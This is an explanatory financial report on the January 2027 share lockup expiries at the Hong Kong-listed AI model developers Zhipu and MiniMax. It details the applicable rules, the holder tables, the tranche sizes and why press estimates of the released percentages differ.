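# The January 2027 lockup expiry at MiniMax and Zhipu

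## What a share lockup is, and how the two companies came to have one

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese companies that develop the large AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants. They listed their shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange one day apart, on 8 and 9 January 2026. A lockup is a legal or contractual ban on selling shares for a set time after a listing, and its expiry is the day the ban ends. When trading opened, founders, staff and early investors owned most of both companies, and lockups stopped nearly all of them from selling. Some of the lockups at both companies last a year, so they expire in January 2027.

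### Why companies lock their holders in

A company that lists usually sells only a small part of itself to the public; Zhipu sold 8.5%. The rest stays with earlier shareholders, who mostly got their shares at much lower prices, and many of them have waited years to sell. If they could all sell on the first day of trading, they might offer several times as many shares as the public had just bought. Buyers who expected this would pay less or not buy at all.

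Founders also know their company better than outsiders do, so a buyer has good reason to worry about a founder who sells in the first week. A lockup keeps founders invested while outsiders see some results. MiniMax, for instance, published its audited 2025 results in March 2026, when its founders still could not sell.

The ban only postpones selling. Shares that holders might have sold gradually over a year can all be sold from a single day, which anyone can look up in the company's filings. A block of locked shares released on the same date is called a tranche, and shares that may soon reach the market are called the overhang. The size of the overhang means little unless compared with the free float, which is the number of shares people can trade now, and with the number traded on an ordinary day.

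Suppose a company has 100 million shares, of which 5 million are in the free float and half a million trade each day. A tranche of 20 million shares is a fifth of the company, but four times the free float. If every holder in the tranche wanted to sell, they would be offering the equivalent of forty days' trading.

Two kinds of investor matter here, pre-IPO investors and cornerstone investors. A pre-IPO investor bought shares before the company's IPO (initial public offering), the sale of shares that goes with a listing. These investors are usually venture funds, though MiniMax's include the internet group Alibaba. A cornerstone investor buys at the listing itself. The company promises it a fixed allotment at the issue price, which everyone in the offering pays, and in return the investor accepts a lockup, usually of six months. This reassures other buyers that a large investor has already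 committed. It also means that part of the offering counts as sold but cannot be traded until the lockup ends.

Cornerstone investors are locked up by contract, but the year-long bans at the two companies come mostly from Hong Kong's Listing Rules and Chinese law. Both companies listed under Chapter 18C of the Listing Rules, which is for specialist technology companies and locks up founders, executives, key researchers and certain large early backers. Chinese law adds a much broader ban for mainland companies. It bars every existing shareholder from selling for twelve months after the listing, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *發售價及配發結果公告* (2026), the allotment announcement that Zhipu published under its registered name. This law applies to Zhipu, a Beijing company, but not to MiniMax, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The one-year lockup therefore covers everyone who held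 Zhipu shares before it listed, but at MiniMax it applies mainly to the people who run the company.

### The two listings

Zhipu sells language models mainly to Chinese businesses and public bodies that want to run them on their own machines. It also charges developers for online access to the same models. MiniMax gets two thirds of its revenue from consumer products, including the chat app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo AI, and the rest from selling businesses and developers access to its models.

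Both companies lose a lot of money. Zhipu took in 724 million yuan (about US$107 million) in 2025 and made an adjusted loss of 3.18 billion yuan, Lee reports in *From scarcity to execution* for the financial news site Bamboo Works. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows revenue of US$79.0 million and an adjusted loss of US$250.9 million.

MiniMax's unadjusted loss was far bigger, at US$1.87 billion, but most of it came from an accounting effect that is relevant to lockups. Before the listing, MiniMax's investors held preferred shares, which the accounts treat as debt. As the company's valuation rose, so did this debt, and MiniMax booked a loss of US$1.59 billion, almost entirely for this reason. That is roughly how much those investors gained on paper in 2025. Their preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing.

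Zhipu listed first, on Thursday 8 January. It sold 37,419,500 new shares at HK$116.20 each (about US$15), raising HK$4,348 million before costs and bringing its total to 440,230,190 shares. Small investors applied for 1,159 times the number of shares first set aside for them. Eleven cornerstone investors took 69% of the offering.

MiniMax followed on the Friday. It had marketed its shares at HK$151 to HK$165 and sold them at the top of that range. The sale raised US$619 million according to The Star's *MiniMax shares double in IPO debut* (2026), or about HK$4.8 billion according to Maples Group, the company's Cayman lawyers. Small investors applied for more than 1,830 times the shares offered to them. MiniMax had 313,635,308 shares in total on 13 March 2026, according to its *The Stock Exchange’s Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* of that date.

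For all the similarity of the two sales, the first days went very differently. MiniMax closed at HK$345, up 109%. Zhipu rose 13%.

### A small float and a very high price

Very few of these shares could trade at first. Subtracting the 25,681,600 cornerstone shares from the 37,419,500 in Zhipu's offering leaves 11,737,900, or 2.7% of the company. Tencent News reporter 胡 (2026) gives MiniMax's initial free float as about 17.07 million shares, or 5.4%, in *解禁首日大跌，MiniMax从4100亿跌回现实*.

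Most commentary on Zhipu's free float leaves out the 5,612,900 additional shares that the banks running the offering had the company issue at the issue price on 4 February. The company then had 445,843,090 shares, of which 43,032,400 came from the offering. Subtracting the cornerstone investors' unchanged holding from the offering shares leaves about 17.35 million outside any lockup, or 3.9% of the company, which is close to MiniMax's figure. In June, Lee still used the earlier figure of 11.74 million and expected the free float to triple when the cornerstone lockups ended in July. With the additional shares included, it would grow to about two and a half times its size.

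About half of Zhipu's shares do not trade in Hong Kong. Mainland companies can have H shares, which trade there, and unlisted shares, which cannot until the company converts them. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) lists 215,701,705 H shares and 224,528,485 unlisted shares on the listing day. The expiry of a lockup does not by itself convert unlisted shares into H shares.

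The size of the free float matters because trades in that small fraction of the shares set the price of the whole company. MiniMax's shares reached their high of HK$1,330 during trading on 18 March. At that price the whole company was worth about HK$417 billion, but the shares that people could trade were worth less than HK$23 billion. A fairly modest amount of money could therefore raise or lower a very large valuation. Zhipu had warned in its allotment announcement that, because so few shareholders held so much of the stock, even small trades might move the price sharply.

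Zhipu's shares were at HK$1,097 on 12 June. The next day the company released a new model, GLM-5.2, just as the American developer Anthropic cut off access to its best models outside the United States. On 22 June the shares touched HK$2,980, according to *同为大模型，为何智谱万亿，Minimax却腰斩？* (2026), from the business site 虎嗅网. That is more than 25 times the issue price and remains Zhipu's peak. The news was good, but it's hard to believe the shares would have nearly tripled in ten days if half of them had been in circulation.

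Xiong Wei, a UBS analyst whom Lee cites, sees two premiums in these prices. One comes from the scarcity of listed companies that build large language models, the other from the small free floats. The second should shrink as lockups end. This seems right, but a small float cannot explain which way a share moves. On the day Zhipu peaked, MiniMax closed at HK$616.50, less than half its high three months earlier, though its free float was just as small. Investors' views of the two businesses had diverged, and thin trading probably magnified the effect on their share prices.

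Both shares have fallen far below their peaks. According to 吕 and 刘 (2026), in *大模型“双雄”较巅峰期合计蒸发9000亿，解禁后迎来商业化大考*, a report for the financial newspaper Yicai, Zhipu closed at HK$1,610 on 7 July, 46% below the peak it had set fifteen days earlier but still almost 14 times its issue price. MiniMax's shares began falling in March. They closed at HK$297.40 on 9 July, according to 胡, 78% below their peak and 80% above the issue price.

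### The calendar of expiries

The lockups end in stages, and only the January ones are still to come.

| Holders may sell from | Company | Whose lockup ends |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2026 | Zhipu | Cornerstone investors |
| 9 July 2026 | MiniMax | Cornerstone investors and many pre-IPO investors |
| October 2026 | MiniMax | A second group of earlier holders |
| 8 January 2027 (Friday) | Zhipu | Everyone who held shares before the listing |
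| 9 January 2027 (Saturday; trading resumes Monday 11 January) | MiniMax | Founders and executive directors |

The July tranches differed greatly in size. Zhipu's was the cornerstone investors' 25.7 million shares, or 5.8% of the company. For MiniMax's, 吕 and 刘 report an estimate of about 146 million shares from the investment bank CICC. Press accounts put that tranche anywhere from 46% to 60% of the company, probably because of confusion over which share count to divide by. MiniMax has Class A shares, which trade in Hong Kong, and Class B shares, which carry extra votes and do not trade. The 146 million shares are 47% of all shares and 63% of Class A shares. Only the 47% figure is comparable with other percentages of the whole company.

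The October tranche is less well documented. 虎嗅网 wrote in June that it would free another 12.44% of MiniMax's shares and expected about 65% of the company to be tradable afterwards, but did not give an exact date.

Share totals have also changed since then, because both companies sold new shares in July 2026 through placements, which are sales to selected investors, usually below the market price. Zhipu placed about 19.8 million H shares. MiniMax placed 35.6 million shares at HK$268, which raised its total to 349,235,308, according to its *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate*. By 11 November, the quotation service etnet listed the total as 352,480,183. The placement reduced the stake of Yan Junjie, MiniMax's chief executive, from 25.2% to 22.7%, although he sold no shares. Any percentage for January therefore depends on which month's share total is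 used.

Company filings give the last day of a lockup, so holders can sell from the following day. Zhipu's allotment announcement gives 7 January 2027, which means its locked-up holders may sell from Friday the 8th. MiniMax's filing gives 8 January for its founders. It also gave 8 July 2026 as the end of an earlier lockup, and 胡 dates that expiry to 9 July, so the matching date in January is the 9th. That is a Saturday, when the exchange is closed. Zhipu's holders will therefore have one full session, on the Friday, to sell before anyone in MiniMax's January tranche can sell on the exchange.

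## Which Zhipu shares come free in January 2027

On Friday 8 January 2027, the lockup ends on 402,810,690 Zhipu shares, which is every share that existed before the company listed. As of July 2026, 178,282,205 of them were H shares. The other 224,528,485 were unlisted shares, which must be converted to H shares before they can trade on the Hong Kong exchange.

### Reading the filings

The best single source for these figures is the allotment announcement that Knowledge Atlas Technology published the day before trading began. Under the heading 禁售承諾 (lockup undertakings), it lists each holder's locked shares, how many of those are H shares, the percentage of the company and the last day of the lockup. For example, one of the venture firm Qiming's funds has 5,905,240 locked shares, of which 2,952,620 are H shares. From 8 January it can sell those H shares, half its stake, on the exchange.

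The five tables under that heading overlap. The founders' shares are listed under key people, controlling shareholders and existing shareholders. The four tables with January dates therefore add up to 713 million shares, although the company had only 440 million. The table of existing shareholders (現有股東) is the one to use for January. Its 65 rows add up to 402,810,690 shares.

Zhipu's prospectus of 30 December 2025 is more useful for background, because a prospectus comes out before the shares are sold and can't include the final allotments. In a Hong Kong prospectus, the share capital chapter separates existing unlisted shares, unlisted shares that will become H shares, and new H shares. Another mainland company's draft prospectus follows the same layout. The chapter on substantial shareholders lists the largest holders, and the underwriting chapter sets out what the company and its holders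 have promised the banks.

For current totals, a reader needs two later filings. One is the February announcement about the additional shares. The other is Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), which has a table of the share classes before and after the July placement. (It misprints the number of additional shares as 5,623,900. Only 5,612,900, the figure in the February announcement, fits the company's total.)

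Knowledge Atlas Technology is now Z.AI Co., Ltd., according to HKEX's *Change of Company English Name* (2026), and its English short name on the exchange has been Z.AI since 17 July 2026. It's therefore safest to look up newer filings by the stock code, 2513.

### The one-year rule

The twelve-month ban on existing shareholders selling their shares comes from Article 160 of China's Company Law. It covers both H shares and unlisted shares, whatever the size of the stake. A lender holding locked shares as security can't enforce that security during the year either.

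Chinese law locks up some holders for much longer than Hong Kong's own rules do. The venture firm Legend Capital and the delivery company Meituan are Zhipu's "pathfinder" investors, the Listing Rules' term for the large early backers that Chapter 18C locks up. Chapter 18C stopped them from selling for only six months, to 7 July 2026, but Chinese law stops them until January 2027, according to a footnote in the allotment announcement. Together they hold 44.3 million shares, more than Zhipu sold in its offering.

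The law restricts old shares, meaning those issued before the offering, whoever owns them. It does not restrict new shares that the same investor bought in the offering. Lingyunguang, an early shareholder, has 1,503,760 old shares that stay locked until January, while the 334,800 that its international arm bought as a cornerstone investor came free in July. The largest cornerstone investor, JSC International Investment Fund, bought 11,985,900 shares in the offering. Knowledge Atlas Technology gives the fund's total at the time of listing as 33,161,010, apparently including shares held by investors closely tied to it. The remaining shares, about 21.2 million, therefore come free in January.

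Article 160 also restricts transfers by directors, supervisors and senior managers. After the first year, they may transfer no more than a quarter of their shares in any one year while in office, and none for six months after they leave. A company can set tighter limits in its articles of association. Any tighter limit at Knowledge Atlas Technology should appear in the share transfer section of its June 2026 articles.

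The yearly cap probably won't hold back many shares in January. The three founders with shares in their own names who were on the board in February 2026 were Liu Debing, Zhang Peng and Li Juanzi. Together they own 4,692,430 of these shares, so the cap would let them transfer about 1.17 million a year. Tang Jie, the largest individual holder, was not on the board, so the cap covers Tang's 26.8 million shares only if Tang counts as a senior manager.

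It's less clear how the cap applies to the three partnerships that Liu controls, which own 100.7 million shares, including 10 million H shares. Even if all of these shares counted as Liu's, a quarter of them would be about 25 million, so the cap wouldn't stop the partnerships from selling all their H shares.

### Founders and staff

Five founders, a partnership and two staff shareholding vehicles together own 133,044,230 shares. The percentages here are of the company's total shares on the listing day, as in the allotment announcement.

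| Holder | Locked shares | % of company | Of which H shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huihui (staff vehicle) | 39,482,710 | 8.97% | 5,922,407 |
| Beijing Lianpai (partnership) | 34,038,390 | 7.73% | 0 |
| Zhideng (staff vehicle) | 27,196,330 | 6.18% | 4,079,450 |
| Tang Jie | 26,835,330 | 6.10% | 0 |
| Li Juanzi | 3,367,760 | 0.76% | 0 |
| Liu Debing (chairman) | 925,150 | 0.21% | 0 |
| Xu Bin | 799,040 | 0.18% | 0 |
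| Zhang Peng | 399,520 | 0.09% | 0 |
| **Total** | **133,044,230** | **30.22%** | **10,001,857** |

None of the founders holds H shares in their own name. The group's only H shares are 15% of each staff vehicle's holding. More than 92% of the group's stake therefore can't trade on the exchange in January unless the company first converts it into H shares.

Staff have interests in Huihui and Zhideng, two vehicles that Liu controls, rather than Zhipu shares of their own. An engineer who wants to cash out on 8 January therefore needs the vehicle to sell. The term "staff shares" is slightly loose, because the company's three executive directors also have interests in the vehicles. Co-founder Wang Shaolan and chief scientist Zhang Bo have stakes through Beijing Lianpai, which Liu also controls.

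The eight holders agreed in April 2023 to act together when they use their rights as shareholders. As Knowledge Atlas Technology describes it, the agreement covers only the use of those rights and is not a lockup. Because of the agreement, Hong Kong's disclosure law treats each holder as having an interest in all the others' shares, so the whole group's holding may appear under one founder's name in a disclosure notice. Adding up eight such notices would count the same shares eight times.

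### Outside investors

The other 57 rows of the table list venture funds, state-backed funds and companies. They own 269,766,460 shares, or 61.3% of the company at the listing. The table below lists every holder with at least 1.5% and combines funds that clearly belong together. Several holders have no common English name and appear in pinyin.

| Holder | Locked shares | % of company | Of which H shares |
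|---|---|---|---|
| Legend Capital (three funds) | 27,109,120 | 6.16% | all |
| Meituan (through Tianjin Sankuai) | 17,217,310 | 3.91% | all |
| Shanghai Yunya and Shanghai Feiya | 16,084,740 | 3.65% | all |
| Haihe Fuxin Youda Fund | 15,698,000 | 3.57% | 4,709,400 |
| Huakong Technology | 15,534,390 | 3.53% | 0 |
| Quande Meijia | 11,349,910 | 2.58% | all |
| Qiming (two funds) | 10,018,930 | 2.28% | 5,009,465 |
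| Xinglian Zhaoji | 9,519,340 | 2.16% | 6,696,856 |
| Zhongguancun Science City | 8,262,110 | 1.88% | 2,478,633 |
| Zhuhai Huafa | 8,262,110 | 1.88% | 2,478,633 |
| Zhihui Linghang | 8,262,110 | 1.88% | 4,131,055 |
| Dachen Chuanghong | 8,233,410 | 1.87% | 2,470,023 |
| Artificial Intelligence Fund | 7,955,740 | 1.81% | 3,977,870 |
| Tongzhi Investment | 7,067,670 | 1.61% | 2,120,300 |
| Tencent | 6,948,540 | 1.58% | all |
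| Duoxiang Network | 6,782,940 | 1.54% | all |
| 37 smaller holders | 85,460,090 | 19.41% | 48,715,553 |
| **Total** | **269,766,460** | **61.28%** | **168,280,348** |

The smaller holders include Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, with 4,953,900 shares (1.13%), and the venture arm of the computer maker Lenovo, with 1,652,420 (0.38%). Zhipu has issued more shares since the listing, which has reduced all of these percentages by about a twentieth.

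The last column probably matters more than the size of the stakes. Twenty-one of these investors converted all their shares into H shares at the listing, and they account for 110.5 million of the H shares that come free. Huakong Technology, with the fifth-largest stake in the table, converted nothing. Many others converted exactly 30% or half, and such round fractions look like deliberate choices. A fund that converted everything wanted to be able to sell in Hong Kong, but that is weak evidence that it will sell in January.

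### Where the 40% comes from

Press reports give a much smaller figure for January than 402.8 million shares. 李 (2026) wrote in the Yicai article *千亿解禁压顶* that about 40% of the company, owned by staff and other holders, would come free in stages from January 2027. Sun (2026) also gave a figure of up to 40% in *China‘s Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong*.

Simple subtraction seems to contradict them. Zhipu had 445,843,090 shares when both articles came out, and 43,032,400 of those came from the offering. That leaves 402,810,690, or 90.35% of the company. (Subtracting 37.4 million instead would leave out the additional shares issued in February.)

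The unlisted shares account for the whole gap. In its February announcement, Knowledge Atlas Technology reported the old shares that had become H shares (39.99% of the company) separately from those that remained unlisted (50.36%), and the two add up to the 90.35%.

| Block of shares | Number | % in February 2026 | % after the July placement | Tradable in Hong Kong from 8 January? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
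| Old shares converted into H shares | 178,282,205 | 39.99% | 38.29% | Yes |
| Unlisted shares | 224,528,485 | 50.36% | 48.22% | Only after conversion |
| H shares from the offering | 43,032,400 | 9.65% | 9.24% | Already tradable |
| H shares from the July placement | 19,780,000 | – | 4.25% | Already tradable |
| **Total** | | **445,843,090** | **465,623,090** | |

The 40% figure is fair for shares that holders can sell on the exchange, and the 90% figure was right for all shares whose lockup ends. After the placement, they are 38.3% and 86.5%, respectively.

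Neither article explains its 40% figure, and another calculation gives nearly the same result. The first two lockup tables in the allotment announcement cover the founders' group and the two pathfinder investors, who together own 177,370,660 shares. That was 39.8% of the company when the articles came out. A reporter who stopped after those two tables would also have written "about 40%", and might well have described the owners as staff and others. That would be the wrong count of the shares that come free, because everyone else's lockup ends on the same day. The January tranche contains 178.3 million H shares whichever calculation the reporters used.

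The mention of staff is misleading, because the two staff vehicles own only 10.0 million of the 178.3 million H shares, or less than 6%. The rest belong to outside investors, many of whom have been waiting to sell since long before the listing.

Fewer than 12 million of Zhipu's 215.7 million H shares were outside a lockup in mid-January 2026. *智谱* (崔, 应, 于 and colleagues, 2026), a report for the broker CSC dated 17 January, nevertheless listed the entire class as tradable.

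### How an unlisted share becomes an H share

H shares and unlisted shares are the same class of ordinary share, but they differ in where they trade and who may buy them. Buyers pay for H shares in Hong Kong dollars, and mainland people and companies generally can't buy them except through approved channels such as Stock Connect, which links the mainland exchanges with Hong Kong's. Unlisted shares can be traded among mainland buyers, qualified foreign institutions and foreign strategic investors, according to the other company's draft prospectus.

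From 8 January, a holder of unlisted shares, such as Tang Jie, may therefore sell them privately. The shares would still be unlisted after the sale, so the buyer would probably want a discount to the Hong Kong price.

To convert them, the holder asks the company to file the conversion with the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the mainland securities regulator. The commission's rules give it 20 working days once the papers are complete, but questions about the filing can make the wait much longer. The Hong Kong exchange must also approve the resulting H shares for trading, and the shares must then move from the mainland register to the Hong Kong register. Conversion creates no new shares, so nobody's percentage of the company changes.

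Zhipu's first 178.3 million converted shares became H shares as part of the listing. In a notice of 30 December 2025, the company, Knowledge Atlas Technology, said it had asked the exchange to admit these shares along with the new ones. A company can also cover the offering and the conversion in one filing with the mainland regulator. In another mainland company's prospectus, for example, a single notice of January 2025 covers the offering, the conversion of some unlisted shares and the Hong Kong listing. Zhipu's remaining unlisted shares would presumably need a separate filing.

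Holders can start converting unlisted shares into H shares before the lockup ends. The 178.3 million shares became H shares a year before anyone could sell them. But the number of unlisted shares was the same in July 2026 as on the listing day, so nobody had converted any more by then.

The company's monthly returns to the exchange will show any later changes. Knowledge Atlas Technology's return for January 2026 lists H shares and unlisted shares separately, with the increase or decrease in each over the month. A conversion would lower the unlisted count and raise the H share count by the same number. If one goes through before 8 January, the tranche that can trade in Hong Kong will be larger than 178.3 million shares.

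### Whether the release comes in stages

All 65 rows in the filings' table of existing shareholders give 7 January 2027 as the last day of the lockup, so the filings don't support 李's claim that the shares come free in stages. 吕 and 刘 also give a single date for the founders, the staff vehicles and the early funds. Sun mentions only January and no stages.

The lockup ends all at once, with no later release date for any of the 178.3 million H shares. Sales may well be spread out, though, because unlisted shares must first be converted and directors can sell only a limited amount each year.

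No holder in the table has a lockup that runs past January. The July placement didn't extend any of these lockups. Its only lockup applies to the company, which promised not to issue more shares for 60 days after the placement closed, with some exceptions. If Zhipu's planned listing on Shanghai's STAR Market goes ahead, it could bring new lockups for the same holders.

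## Which MiniMax shares come free in January 2027

The January expiry at MiniMax covers 91,494,505 shares, all held by or for its four executive directors. These shares made up 29.2% of the company in March 2026 and, after it issued more shares, 26.0% on 11 November. The directors could first sell them on the exchange on Monday 11 January. About 15.5 million staff shares may come free at the same time, but their date is less certain. Nearly all the outside investors were due to be free to sell by October 2026.

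### Exchange rules and contracts

Each MiniMax holder's lockup depends on Hong Kong's Listing Rules and on what that holder promised when the company listed, because China's one-year ban doesn't apply to MiniMax.

One of those rules restricts the controlling shareholder of any newly listed company, normally someone with at least 30% of the votes. For six months after the listing, that person can't sell any shares. For the next six months, they can sell as long as they remain a controlling shareholder. At MiniMax, the complete ban ended on 8 July 2026, and the ban on giving up control ends on 8 January 2027.

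MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular to shareholders, lists chief executive Yan Junjie and six of the companies in Yan's holding structure as the controlling shareholders. After the July placement, Yan had 22.7% of the shares but about 69% of the votes, because the two founders own all the Class B shares, which have ten votes each on most matters, while Class A shares have one. If every share had one vote, Yan would fall short of the 30% threshold for a controlling shareholder.

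Yan has so many votes that the ban on giving up control barely limits share sales. A Class B share becomes an ordinary one-vote share when its owner sells it, so Yan loses ten votes for each one sold. After the placement, Yan could still have sold about 62 million of 79 million shares and kept 30% of the votes.

Chapter 18C is the rule that stops Yan from selling, because it bans all sales, no matter how many votes the seller would keep. It also covers the other founder, Yun Yeyi, who isn't a controlling shareholder.

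### When the founders' lockup ends

The length of a Chapter 18C lockup depends on the company's revenue. If a company lists before its annual revenue reaches HK$250 million, the exchange classes it as "Pre-Commercial" and locks up its founders' shares for 24 months and its pathfinder investors' shares for 12. At a company with more revenue, the lockup is 12 months for founders and six for pathfinder investors.

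MiniMax listed as a Pre-Commercial Company, so its founders' lockup was due to last until January 2028. Its 2025 revenue, about HK$616 million, was well over the threshold for a Commercial Company, and it applied to be reclassified. On 13 March 2026, MiniMax announced the exchange's approval and the new lockup dates. The lockup on all four executive directors now ends on 8 January 2027. For the two pathfinder investors, the game developer miHoYo and the venture firm IDG, the Chapter 18C lockup ended on 8 July 2026.

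One of the conflicting dates in the press comes from the original lockup terms. TMTPost's *4100亿跌到1000亿，MiniMax怎么了？*, published on 6 July, gives January 2028 as the end of the founders' lockup and January 2027 as the end of miHoYo's and IDG's. The exchange had shortened those terms almost four months earlier.

Two other reports are harder to interpret. Liu (2026), in *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元*, wrote on 9 July that the founding team had voluntarily set a 12-month lockup. A day later, 胡 wrote that the founders, with about 28.7% of the company, were reportedly willing to add 12 months. There are three ways to read this:

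- Twelve months from the listing would end in January 2027 and add nothing to the exchange's rule.
- Twelve months from the July expiry would end in July 2027.
- Twelve months on top of the present lockup would end in January 2028, which would restore the original term.

Neither article cites a filing or gives a start date for the extra period, so the date to use is still 8 January 2027, from the company's own table. The founders' willingness to accept a longer lockup isn't binding. A signed undertaking could remove up to 89.9 million shares from the January tranche, and MiniMax would probably announce it through the exchange.

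Even without an extension, the directors may be unable to sell in January. The exchange's code on directors' dealings bars directors from trading in their company's shares for the 60 days before it publishes annual results, or since the end of the financial year, if that period is shorter. MiniMax published its 2025 results on 2 March 2026. If it publishes its 2026 results by about 12 March 2027, the ban will apply on 11 January, and none of the four directors could sell until after the results.

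### The directors' shares

The percentages below use the share totals for 13 March (313,635,308) and 11 November (352,480,183).

| Holder | Class B shares | Class A shares | Total | % in March | % in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie | 74,102,534 | 5,000,000 | 79,102,534 | 25.22% | 22.44% |
| Yun Yeyi | 7,000,000 | 3,814,065 | 10,814,065 | 3.45% | 3.07% |
| Zhou Yucong | 0 | 1,010,724 | 1,010,724 | 0.32% | 0.29% |
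| Zhao Pengyu | 0 | 567,182 | 567,182 | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| **Total** | **81,102,534** | **10,391,971** | **91,494,505** | **29.17%** | **25.96%** |

The 28.7% that 胡 gives for the founders is Yan's and Yun's March percentages added together. Since the placement, it has been about 25.5%.

Yan holds shares through four companies. The largest holder, Alpha EXP, has 62,593,180 shares and belongs almost entirely to a trust set up for Yan's benefit. MiniMax Awakening has 11,509,339, MiniMax Matrix has 5,000,000 and MiniMax Limited has 15. Yun owns about a third of MiniMax Matrix, but MiniMax's table counts all 5,000,000 shares under Yan.

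Yun, Zhou and Zhao hold options on the Class A shares listed for them. A staff vehicle called MiniMax Gene already holds the shares and will transfer them when the three directors exercise the options. MiniMax specifies that the lockup still applies after the transfer.

Class B shares make up 89% of the directors' total. A founder who wants to sell them on the exchange must first convert them into Class A shares, one for one. This should be much quicker than converting Zhipu's unlisted shares because it doesn't require a filing with the mainland securities regulator. According to its offer notice of 31 December 2025, MiniMax had already applied to list the Class A shares created by converting its pre-listing Class B shares.

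Fear of losing control is unlikely to keep Yan from selling a moderate number of shares. Selling 10 million Class B shares just after the July placement would have cut Yan's share of the votes from 69% to about 65%.

### Staff shares

MiniMax Gene holds 20,890,736 Class A shares for people, mainly staff, who hold options granted before the listing. The three directors' options account for 5,391,971 of these shares. The other 15,498,765 made up 4.9% of the company in March and 4.4% in November.

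The March table doesn't give an expiry date for those 15.5 million shares, because Chapter 18C locks up only founders and other key people. Any lockup on the shares must come from a contract. According to Liu, no staff shares came free in July, so these could come free in October, January or later.

The 15.5 million staff shares seem most likely to come free in January. In June, 虎嗅网 expected about 65% of the company to be tradable after the October expiry. Subtracting the founders' 86.1 million existing shares and everything in MiniMax Gene leaves 206.6 million shares, or 65.9% of the March total. If the staff shares also came free in October, the figure would be closer to 71%. This is only indirect evidence, since 虎嗅网 gives a rounded figure and doesn't discuss staff shares.

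If the staff shares come free in January, the tranche grows to 106,993,270 shares, or 30.4% of the November total. Before selling, staff must still earn the right to use their options (vesting) and then exercise them.

Two newer arrangements for staff should add little to the January tranche. On 23 June, MiniMax granted awards over 1,168,776 Class A shares. It will issue these as new shares when the awards vest. Of these, 908,535 were for employees, 250,000 for Zhao and the rest for service providers. Zhao's awards vest over about five and a half years, with only 25,000 shares due in the first 12 months.

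The other arrangement could eventually be much larger. In a letter to staff on 10 July, Yan promised to give team members 4% of the company's shares over four years and put another 1% into a fund for open-source projects, according to JRJ's *1个智谱≈8个Minimax，港股“AI大模型双雄”面临解禁大考！* (2026). Based on the share total after the placement, that is about 17.5 million shares, more than a fifth of Yan's stake. They would come from Yan's own holding, so the January tranche already includes them. Yan presumably can't transfer any until the lockup ends.

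### The July and October tranches

MiniMax had 280,058,068 shares before the listing. It offered 25,389,220 new ones, and the banks running the sale could add as many as 8,188,020 more. They must have added all of them, because the three numbers sum to exactly the March total of 313,635,308.

| Group | Shares (millions) | % of March total | When they come free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers in the offering, except cornerstone investors | 17.1 | 5.4% | At the listing |
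| Cornerstone investors | 16.5 | 5.3% | July 2026 |
| Outside pre-IPO investors | 173.1 | 55.2% | Mostly July 2026, most of the rest in October |
| Staff, except executive directors | 15.5 | 4.9% | Probably January 2027 |
| Executive directors | 91.5 | 29.2% | January 2027 |
| **Total** | **313.6** | **100%** | |

The outside pre-IPO investors are by far the largest group. The next table shows their holdings at the listing, excluding shares they bought as cornerstone investors. Alibaba, for example, spent another US$30 million in the offering, enough for about 1.4 million shares.

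| Outside pre-IPO investor | Shares | % of March total |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 38,247,987 | 12.20% |
| XAM, MNM and Hillhouse's Miheng (related funds) | 19,986,852 | 6.37% |
| miHoYo | 17,928,178 | 5.72% |
| HongShan | 10,668,040 | 3.40% |
| IDG | 7,836,950 | 2.50% |
| MPC VII | 7,772,332 | 2.48% |
| Tencent | 7,232,084 | 2.31% |
| Lingham Beauty and Forever Gain | 5,295,451 | 1.69% |
| Shunwei (four entities) | 4,932,039 | 1.57% |
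| Smaller holders | 53,164,885 | 16.95% |
| **Total** | **173,064,798** | **55.18%** |

TMTPost names several of the investors whose lockups ended in July, including Alibaba, Hillhouse, the HongShan group, Future Capital, and state-backed funds such as those of the insurer China Life.

虎嗅网 has the best estimate for July, 46.44% of the company, which comes to 145.7 million shares. Subtracting the cornerstone investors' 16.5 million leaves about 129 million held by pre-IPO investors. For October, 虎嗅网 gives 12.44%, which is another 39.0 million shares. TMTPost gives 18.65% for October and dates that expiry three months after July's, so around 9 October. Neither names the October holders. Their October figures differ by 18 or 19 million shares, depending on the share total used. Staff shares could account for most of the difference, but so could miHoYo's stake.

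miHoYo and IDG may not have been free to sell when their Chapter 18C lockup ended in July. MiniMax notes in a footnote to its March table that both had also given voluntary undertakings. If those last a full year, as TMTPost's January 2027 date would imply, another 25.8 million shares belong in the January tranche.

The published totals leave too few shares for that. Cornerstone and outside pre-IPO investors together held 189.6 million locked shares. 虎嗅网 reports July and October tranches that total 184.7 million, which leaves only 4.9 million for any later date. TMTPost's percentages leave at most 16.5 million, even if its October tranche includes all the staff shares. Both investors' shares therefore probably came free in 2026, although only the text of the undertakings could confirm this.

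### Why the July percentages disagree

Estimates of the July tranche differed partly because sources counted different holders. The Standard (2026) counted only the 16.5 million cornerstone shares, about a ninth of CICC's estimate. JRJ put the tranche at 153 million shares. The rest of the disagreement comes from using different share totals and from confusing the tranche with the free float after its release.

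| Figure | Where it appears | Likely calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | The Standard's share count | 16.5 million cornerstone shares ÷ 313.6 million |
| 44.85% | TMTPost | 137.0 million ÷ 305.4 million, or 140.7 million ÷ 313.6 million |
| 46.44% | 虎嗅网 | 145.7 million ÷ 313.6 million |
| 48.9% | JRJ | 153.4 million ÷ 313.6 million |
| 51% | 胡, as the top of a range | Possibly the free float after July: (17.1 + 145.7) ÷ 313.6 million = 51.9% |
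| 63% | Liu, citing CICC and others | 146 million ÷ 232.5 million Class A shares |
| 65% | 虎嗅网, for the free float after October | (17.1 + 145.7 + 39.0) ÷ 313.6 million = 64.3% |

The 305.4 million in TMTPost's row is the number of shares MiniMax would have had if the banks hadn't added shares to the offering. TMTPost probably used this total, because its 5.24% for miHoYo matches the larger of miHoYo's two holdings divided by 305.4 million. 胡 explicitly uses the same total to calculate Alibaba's 12.52% and miHoYo's 5.87%. With the March total, those stakes are 12.20% and 5.72%.

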